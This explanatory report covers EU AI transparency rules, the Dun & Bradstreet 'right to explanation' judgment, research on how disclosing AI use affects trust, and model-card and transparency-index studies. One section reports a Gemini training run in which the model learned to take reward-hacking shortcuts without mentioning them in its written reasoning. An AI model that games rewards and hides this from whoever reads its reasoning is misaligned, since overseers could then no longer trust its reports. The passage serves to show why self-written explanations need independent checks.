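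Leaving the method open makes sense because the same article covers exam software and medical devices, and explanation methods change faster than laws. But it also means nobody can say exactly when a system is transparent enough. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this uncertainty in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* by translating the Act into checks that an assessor can carry out. They grouped its duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They divided the checks into controls, which look at procedures and documents, and tests, which measure how the system behaves.

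A control can confirm that the instructions for use include a paragraph on accuracy, but only a trial with loan officers can show whether they understand it. Designers had the same trouble with the word "accessible" in IEEE 7001. Buscemi and colleagues accept that other people could reasonably break the requirements down differently, so their checks are one of several possible interpretations until official standards settle the matter.

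### What deployers must do and tell people

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this case the bank, to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the bank must stop using the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

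The bank also has to keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be too short for the auditor in the earlier example, who wanted to rerun a refusal after two years. But banks must store these logs with the records that financial services law requires, and those rules may set a longer period.

Article 26 contains much less about informing affected people. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. *Deployer obligations*, published by the Austrian regulator RTR, includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements and filtering applications among those that employers must announce to staff representatives. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, if its use is listed in an annex to the Act, as hiring and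 credit are. A bank, for example, must tell a credit applicant that they are subject to the system, but Article 26 doesn't require it to pass on error rates or reasons. Article 86, which the next section discusses, gives some people a right to an explanation.

Most of the information goes from the developer to the deployer. The deployer reports risks and serious incidents back, and the affected person gets about one sentence. This arrangement makes some sense, because an applicant has no use for a list of hardware requirements, and a bank that sees thousands of decisions is much better placed than any applicant to notice that a model is failing. But some of what the bank learns, such as how often the model is wrong, would also interest applicants.

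### The four duties of Article 50

Article 50 concerns people who talk to an AI system, encounter its output or are filmed by it. The table summarises the text in EduVerse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* and splits the last duty in two because its exceptions differ.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Developer | The interaction is obviously with AI; authorised use against crime, unless the public uses the system to report crimes |
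| Mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Developer | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised use against crime |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories from biometric data | Deployer | Lawful use against crime |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Authorised use against crime; a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
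| Label generated or manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review or editorial control, if somebody holds editorial responsibility; authorised use against crime |

People must receive the information clearly, and no later than when they first interact with the system or are exposed to it. Much depends on what counts as "obvious" or "standard", the main subject of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

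For chatbots, one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The European Commission says that a clause in the terms and conditions, a chatbot named "assistant", or a general statement that "Services on this website use AI" is not enough on its own. It expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to form attachments, as with financial advice or AI companions, but warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks. AI agents that book tables or negotiate contracts must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

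According to the guidelines, the exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. The duty covers only direct interaction, so if a human employee answers a customer with the help of AI suggestions, nobody has to tell the customer, even though a chatbot might have given almost the same answer.

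The marks are meant to be read by software. A developer can, for example, hide a watermark in an image or add metadata to the file, and must make sure that people who come across the content have a way to detect the mark. The technique must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible, and developers may take cost into account. A summary needs a mark, but a translation does not, because the European Commission treats it as standard editing. The duty does not cover source code.

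The duty on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation falls on whoever uses the system. A museum that photographs visitors' faces to sort them into age groups has to put up a visible notice at each entrance to the room, but the Act doesn't require the notice to give the museum's reason for sorting them. Data protection law may require that separately.

The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than everyday usage does. Its definition covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, and the European Commission treats things that could plausibly exist as existing. An advertisement with a generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one, because nobody would believe it. Private individuals don't have to label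 deepfakes made for purely personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. This exemption covers many of the fakes that people are likely to see, although the developer of the tool still has to mark them.

### A newspaper's website

Suppose a local newspaper buys a chatbot from a software firm to answer questions about subscriptions. The firm, which sells the chatbot under its own name, must build in a notice to readers, such as "You are interacting with an AI system". It must also mark the chatbot's replies in a form that software can read. If the newspaper had developed the chatbot itself, it would have both duties.

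The newspaper also uses AI to summarise a reporter's article about a town council decision. Because the summary informs the public about a matter of public interest, the newspaper has to label it unless the editorial exception applies. For the exception to apply, someone competent has to examine the substance of the summary, including its facts, and not just correct the spelling. A person or company also has to hold editorial responsibility for the publication, and the European Commission wants readers to be able to find out easily who that is. If the newspaper runs the approved summary through an AI tool again to make it livelier, and the tool changes the substance, the exception no longer applies.

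If a reader instead asks a chatbot for a summary of the week's news, the answer needs no label, because only that reader sees it and the newspaper hasn't published it. The reader already knows from the chatbot's notice that the answer comes from AI.

The newspaper illustrates the article with a realistic AI-generated image of the mayor arguing with protesters, which never happened. The image is a deepfake, and the newspaper has to label it visibly even if the editor-in-chief approved it, because the editorial exception covers only text. The image generator's hidden watermark isn't enough, since readers would need a tool to find it. If the image were obviously satirical, the newspaper could make the label less intrusive but couldn't leave it out.

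A page can thus carry a labelled AI image next to unlabelled AI-written text. A reader who sees no label on an article can conclude at most that somebody checked it, not that a human wrote it.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It covers only developers' duty to mark content and deployers' duty to label deepfakes and text. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, judged it adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, and authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The guidelines advise it to compare its measures with those in the Code, and warn that it may receive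 more requests for information.

This makes the Code somewhat less voluntary than it sounds, since companies that don't sign it still have to compare their practices with it. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that violate Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

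### The dates and the delay

The Act's high-risk rules for hiring, credit and the other uses in its annex were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The timetable below is based on the main changes listed by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, except the marking duty for older systems |
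| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 26, for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover |

Nobody has to go back and label content published before the labelling duty takes effect. But the duty does apply if a newspaper generates an article in July 2026 and publishes it in September.

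In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that they set new dates because compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The technical standards that would show developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the procedures for assessing systems. Buscemi and colleagues confirm that the work on standards was still unfinished in December 2025. The Commission had originally wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of this supporting work, but, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

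The obvious criticism is that the delay leaves affected people less protected. A bank's chatbot must already tell customers that it is an AI, but under the AI Act the bank needn't tell applicants until December 2027 that a high-risk system helped to refuse their loan. The refusal matters far more to them than whether the chatbot is an AI. The delay leaves applicants without this protection for 16 months, even though the preamble refers to easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection".

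Missing standards also justify delaying some duties more than others. A developer may well need a standard to know how to measure and report accuracy, but a bank doesn't need one to tell applicants about the system in a sentence. The lawmakers could have kept the original date for the duty to inform applicants and postponed the rest. One could reply that a bank first has to know whether its system is high-risk, and that a duty has little effect before there is an authority to enforce it. But these reasons seem to justify only a shorter delay than the one for the most technical duties.

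### What disclosure does to trust

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* summarises 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently placed less trust in someone who admitted using AI. Trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using it for grading, by 18% when a company disclosed it in an advertisement, and by 20% when a graphic designer disclosed it to clients.

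In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse. Everybody read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half, chosen at random, saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. All then rated how much they trusted the director. The average was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

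The gap of 0.43 points is about 15% of the higher score, which is close to the earlier results. But a percentage on a rating scale depends on where the scale starts, so researchers usually divide the gap by the typical spread of the answers. This gives an effect size, d, of 0.46, which is close to medium by convention. If answers follow a bell curve and we pair a random person who saw the disclosure with one who didn't, the one who didn't will trust the director more about 63% of the time. With only 94 participants, a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.05 to 0.87, so this experiment alone can't rule out almost no effect or a large one. A replication found the same pattern, and the 13 earlier experiments make it unlikely that the effect is a fluke.

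Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because disclosing AI use makes someone's way of working seem unusual, which makes them seem less committed to their job and less authentic. The ratings fit this account, as do written answers from 76 people who objected to a personnel manager shortlisting applicants with ChatGPT. Some of the 76 accused her of "taking the easy route". The evidence for the order of these steps is weaker than for the fall in trust. The experiment varied only the disclosure, and participants rated everything else in the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked the director may have marked him down on every question.

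The effect may also depend on how much an organisation discloses. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for news articles. It notes that little was known about it, although several studies had suggested that disclosing AI use lowers readers' trust. The question matters for newspapers because they can meet their duty under Article 50 with a short label but are free to explain more.

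### Whether lost trust counts against disclosure

These results could mean that a disclosure rule punishes the people who follow it, since they lose trust that they would have kept by hiding their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann worry that this penalty will encourage concealment, and point out that it applies even when the work is equally good.

But the comparison group in the warehouse experiment trusted the director without knowing how he had written the letter, and presumably most of them assumed that he had written it himself. If people care whether a manager writes his own dismissal letters, the extra trust came from a false assumption, and the disclosure corrected it. On this view, a notice that never changed anybody's trust would be useless. The European Commission's guidelines give a similar aim for the chatbot notice, which should help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid relying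 on a system too much, but they contain no promise that people will trust companies more.

To calibrate trust, a label should lower it a lot when the work is poor and little or not at all when the work is good. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because everyone in the warehouse study read the same letter. A better test would give people both accurate and inaccurate AI summaries, with and without a label. A label that helped readers judge would lower trust mainly in the inaccurate summaries, while one that lowered trust equally in both would only penalize the use of AI.

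A bare label probably can't do much better than that, because it is the same on a summary from a system that is nearly always right as on one from a system that is often wrong. People would need something like an error rate to adjust their trust sensibly. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to supply such information, but only to deployers. This may also help explain why German respondents in a survey discussed later ranked notice low.

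The risk that people will hide their AI use is an argument against voluntary disclosure, but not necessarily against a legal duty to disclose. People who disclose stand out when others don't. If everyone has to disclose and authorities enforce the rule, honest companies no longer lose trust to secretive ones, and AI use may come to seem less unusual. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the two researchers' own University of Arizona article, says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. It also reports that people lose even more trust in someone whose AI use comes out later. How well silence protects trust therefore depends on the chance of exposure.

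The experiments only partly match the Act's duties. The director's letter would need no label, because he didn't publish it, and no notice, because his employees weren't dealing with an AI system. Newspapers are a closer match. They can avoid the label by having an editor check the facts, and if the label reduces readers' trust, they would have an incentive to do so that the lawmakers may not have intended. Articles will become more accurate if editors do check the facts, but if editors only glance at the text, readers will get unchecked AI writing without a label. To prove that this happened, an authority would have to reconstruct what the editor did.

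## The refused phone contract: what Europe's top court counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions based on personal data, whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions of this kind, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

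The GDPR does not define "meaningful". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what the phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute over a phone contract. The facts below come from that judgment.

### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

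The company had given CK little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. It also found that the company had infringed Article 15, or had at least failed to justify withholding more information. The ruling became final, but the company gave CK nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined because it thought the company had done enough.

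CK went to court again, this time in Vienna, and the judges there had to decide what exactly the company owed her. They appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

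The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company was to supply a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The information CK received said that her credit standing was very good, as the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) also notes. Yet the actual assessment had presented her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. In February 2022 it therefore asked the Court of Justice what an explanation must contain, whether CK must be able to check whether it is true, and what happens if the proof includes trade secrets or other people's data.

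### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars began arguing about the first of these questions before the GDPR applied. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular decision. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Article 22 lists the binding safeguards, and explanation is not among them, although the European Parliament had wanted to include it. The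 three also pointed out that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to inform people when obtaining their data, usually before there is any decision to explain.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable that person to use other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations can be separated. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the model and knows their own data can work out their result. This is true of the loan formula in the first section, but it is less helpful for a large neural network, because nobody can follow the model as a whole.

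If Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right, a bank would only have to tell every applicant that it scores income and debt. On Selbst and Powles's reading, a refused applicant could also demand enough information to see what had counted against them.

### How the court decided

The judges began by comparing translations of the wording. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require the information to be "useful", the Romanian "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish important, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't pick the least demanding one. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the ruling uses both words.

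The court then considered the surrounding articles. Article 12 requires companies to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language, and this applies to everything people receive under Article 15.

Finally, the court considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision or give their view of it if they don't understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles make a very similar argument. The court also relied on the preamble, and concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and what result it produced.

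CK can therefore require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce her credit profile. The company must do so even if the calculation is complex.

The judgment settles the main dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi by finding a right to an explanation of individual results in a binding article of the GDPR. But the right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, a limit they had stressed. If a loan officer examines each application and is free to overrule the model, the bank may owe the applicant no explanation under the GDPR.

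The court had already made this limit less important in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, the German credit agency. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, that an automated credit score now counts as a decision under Article 22 if somebody else's choice to enter into a contract depends decisively on it. Otherwise a credit agency could say it only calculates the score, a phone operator could say it only reads the score, and the customer would get an explanation from neither.

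### Which explanations would be enough

The court ruled out giving a complex formula by itself or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right exists, were two of the three researchers who introduced the idea.

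The table applies the judgment to the refused loan applicant from the first section, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10 (in thousands) and scores 30 against a pass mark of 40. The court addressed only the first two kinds of answer and, in general terms, the counterfactual. The other assessments are inferences from its reasoning.

| What the bank tells the applicant | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
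| The complete formula of a complex model | No |
| Every step of the calculation in detail | No |
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | Almost certainly not, since an Austrian court had already rejected this answer |
| "We used your income and debt. With an income of 35, you would have got the loan" | Probably |
| "Compared with the average applicant, your income cost you 20 points" | Doubtful, because it doesn't mention debt |
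| Reasons taken from a simpler model that imitates the real one | Only if they match what the real model did |

The feature attribution in the fifth row is mathematically correct, but it gives the debt no share of the shortfall, so a letter about the main factors would leave it out. The court wants people to understand which of their personal data the company used, and the bank did use the debt. A bank that relies on SHAP or a similar method should therefore list all the data it used, as well as the factors with the largest shares.

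A counterfactual alone has the same defect, since a sentence about income doesn't reveal that debt mattered. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must understand which data the company used "and how they have been used", a slightly stricter requirement than the corresponding sentence of the judgment. The press release isn't binding, but a cautious bank would list the data and add a few counterfactuals.

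The court objected only to "complex" formulas, so a simple one, such as a sum with two inputs and a pass mark, might count as an explanation. SCHUFA's new score, which awards points for twelve criteria, might also qualify if the agency tells each person how many points they received for each. The judgment does not prevent a company from publishing its formula. The English title of a commentary by the Geneva banking-law centre CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, suggests otherwise, but it is a machine translation, and "must not" should presumably read "need not".

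The judges did not say which counterfactual a company should choose. The bank can mention the higher income without mentioning the smaller debt that would also have been enough, even though paying off debt may be much easier for the applicant. This omission is legally defensible, because the court regards the explanation mainly as a means of contesting a decision, and advice on how to succeed next time serves a different purpose. Someone who wants to contest a refusal first needs to know whether the bank had the facts right.

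Another part of Article 15 entitles applicants to the data itself, which they can check for errors. Suppose the bank recorded a debt of 10 when the applicant owed 6. With the correct figure the score is 60 − 18 = 42, and the bank should have approved the loan. The applicant can find this mistake by reading the bank's record of their debt, knowing only that the formula uses debt.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

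Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if granting access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests have to be weighed in each case and a national law can't fix the result in advance.

A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or personal data about others, must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. According to the GDPR's preamble, concern for trade secrets should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". To count as a trade secret under EU law, information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

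In CK's case, the formula may well meet these conditions, and the list of scores the expert requested contains other people's data. The Vienna judges could examine both, check whether the company had scored CK by the same rule as everyone else, and tell her the answer without showing her either.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to explaining a score, because the company can do that without handing over its formula. It therefore has less to protect than its lawyers argued. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of 35 would have been enough, it reveals one point on the line between refusal and approval. Two such points would reveal the whole line for the toy formula, which has only two inputs, but a competitor would need far more to reconstruct a real credit model.

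Trade secrets matter much more when somebody wants to check an explanation, because the checker may need the model. The court did not give CK a right to check the explanation herself, but it did address the contradiction in her case. If the company never gave her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she is entitled to it. If the two results differ, the company must explain how it arrived at the one the operator used. Explaining the "equal weighting" calculation clearly would not help CK if the operator received a score from a different calculation.

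If the check is left to an authority, CK has to trust an examination she may not be allowed to see. The authority also needs people who can carry it out, and the Vienna court had to hire an expert just to say what information was relevant. The process is also slow. The judgment came more than five years after CK won her case in Austria, and the dispute then had to go back to Vienna because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law.

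### The explanation right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Parliament added it fairly late, and neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' position included anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the only true individual right in the Act, which mostly regulates AI systems as products.

The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, which covers uses such as credit scoring, hiring, exams and public benefits. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are on the list but exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the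 system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The right in Article 86 is broader than the one in the GDPR because it can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. According to the preamble, the decision has to rest mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that in principle any use of the system that could substantially influence the outcome is enough, since Article 86 would otherwise add almost nothing to the GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment. An applicant whose loan officer looked at the score, asked a few questions and then refused would probably have a right under Article 86 but might have none under the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives someone such a right.

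It is narrower in other ways. It covers only AI systems, so a company that adds up a few points by a fixed rule may not be covered, whereas the GDPR applies to any automated calculation. It is also hard to apply to cases like CK's, in which one company ran the scoring system and another made the decision. The duty falls on a deployer that makes a decision, and the phone operator could argue that it only bought a score and never used the AI system.

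Article 86 formally started to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX of the Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the Act's general start date as unchanged.

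People may not be able to use the right yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring and the other listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that, until then, it legally has no high-risk system. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, which is already in the Act. The bank's argument seems stronger because, under the amended transitional rules, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

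Under those transitional rules, if a bank bought its credit model in 2025 and nobody changes it much, refused applicants may never get an explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027. The Act sets final deadlines for systems intended for public authorities (2 August 2030) and for AI components of certain large-scale EU IT systems (31 December 2030), but neither deadline covers a private bank's credit model. Until the right takes practical effect, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

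The GDPR itself may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposals are part of the same package as the AI law, and the IT security firm usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027. People who want an explanation so they can contest a decision should still get one, since the court has called this the main purpose of the explanation, but companies could try to argue that such requests are abusive.

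### Systems that write out their own reasons

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be true as well as readable. An expert can check the explanation of a points formula by redoing the calculation. This is harder with a large language model because it can write fluent reasons for its own answers. If a bank asked one to assess an application and sent the applicant the paragraph it produced, the paragraph would be concise and intelligible, but the model might have reached its answer in some other way.

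An accident at Google shows how an AI model's account of its reasoning can differ from what it actually did. AI developers train models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

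Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

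In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

The experiment was small, and it tested a model that Google does not sell on training tasks, not on letters to loan applicants. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its written reasoning remained informative. But a bank could create similar pressure without meaning to. If it trained a model to write refusal letters that lead to few complaints, the model might learn to leave out the reasons people object to, whether or not it still acted on them.

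The bank can test such a letter without trusting the model's own account. If the letter gives low income as the reason, the bank can raise the income in the application, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The bank can also change something the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's address. If that turns a refusal into an approval, the letter left out something important. Language models can answer the same question differently, so the bank would have to repeat each test many times and compare the refusal rates.

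The court suggested these same comparisons as an explanation for CK. Applicants can't run them themselves, but an authority can if the bank has kept the application and the version of the model that assessed it.

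## What companies disclose about their most capable models

The systems in the previous sections mostly do one job, such as scoring loan applicants. The most capable AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and many companies build products on them. Researchers often call them foundation models, and EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. A bank whose chatbot runs on one of these models knows only what the developer has told it or the public about the model, so the bank can't explain anything the developer hasn't disclosed.

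### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a published document that describes an AI model, how it was tested, and what its limits are. A system card describes a product built on a model, so it also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. In practice, developers use the two names loosely.

In 2019, researchers at Google proposed the model card, which covers a model's intended use, the factors that affect its accuracy, its measured performance, the data used to test it, and ethical considerations. A card for the toy loan formula might state that it is meant for small consumer loans, that it is wrong about one borrower in ten, and that nobody has tested it on the self-employed. Model cards became common after Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, adopted them.

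System cards for the best-known models are usually long and consist largely of test results and descriptions of safeguards. In the GPT-4 system card, for example, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated filters catch people who break its usage rules. The cards are hard to compare, and few end users know they exist. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, is partly meant to make gaps in disclosure easier to spot.

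Developers write their own model cards and decide what to include. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked how well model cards match what ethics guidelines ask for. They compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, including ALTAI, the EU checklist described earlier, as well as three documentation formats, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. ALTAI alone contains 34 of the requirements, and Google's original format contains 20. Five cards praised in earlier studies covered 13 requirements between them, and five cards for models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025 covered 11.

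All ten cards described the quality of the data, the training or the results, and almost all stated what the model was for. None addressed explainability, and none described how a person could override the model, which Puhlfürß and colleagues count under user autonomy. Some warned that the model might be biased but gave hardly any detail on how the developer had looked for bias or reduced it. No card mentioned trade-offs, such as between accuracy and fairness, although guidelines often discuss them.

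Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat model cards as marketing, which would explain why capabilities get so much space. Some of the gaps have a more innocent explanation. The guidelines mostly concern finished systems, while a card on Hugging Face describes a model that nobody has yet built into a product. For instance, whoever turns the model into a chatbot is responsible for telling people that they are talking to an AI. But this doesn't excuse leaving out information about fairness, because outsiders can't check training data for bias without access to it.

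Ten cards are a small sample, and none is a system card for a leading commercial chatbot. But *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that also found the information uneven and often lacking.

### Scoring companies on 100 indicators

The best-known measure of what large developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens afterwards.

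For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others from public documents, using an AI agent to search for information the team had missed. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the exercise.

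| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Companies disclose least about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for its basic properties, such as size and languages, and 31% for how they obtained it. They earned 25% for usage data and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. By contrast, they earned 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use, and all 13 published their terms of use.

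Even published test results can be hard to interpret. Twelve companies reported tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that figure, a high score might mean the model is good at a task or has already seen the answers. Developers can use capability results to sell a model, but evidence of risks can help someone sue them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time.

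### Why the average fell by 17 points

Most of the fall in the average transparency score, from 58 to 41, comes from a change in the list of companies. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. Roughly 11 of the 17 points come from replacing the five companies that dropped out after 2024, which had averaged about 63, with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

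According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. All nine returning companies had written their own reports in 2024, which let them add facts they had never published. In 2025 the index team had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The average score of the other seven fell only from 56 to 54, but individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and the software firm Writer gained 16, while the other five all lost points, including Meta, which lost 29.

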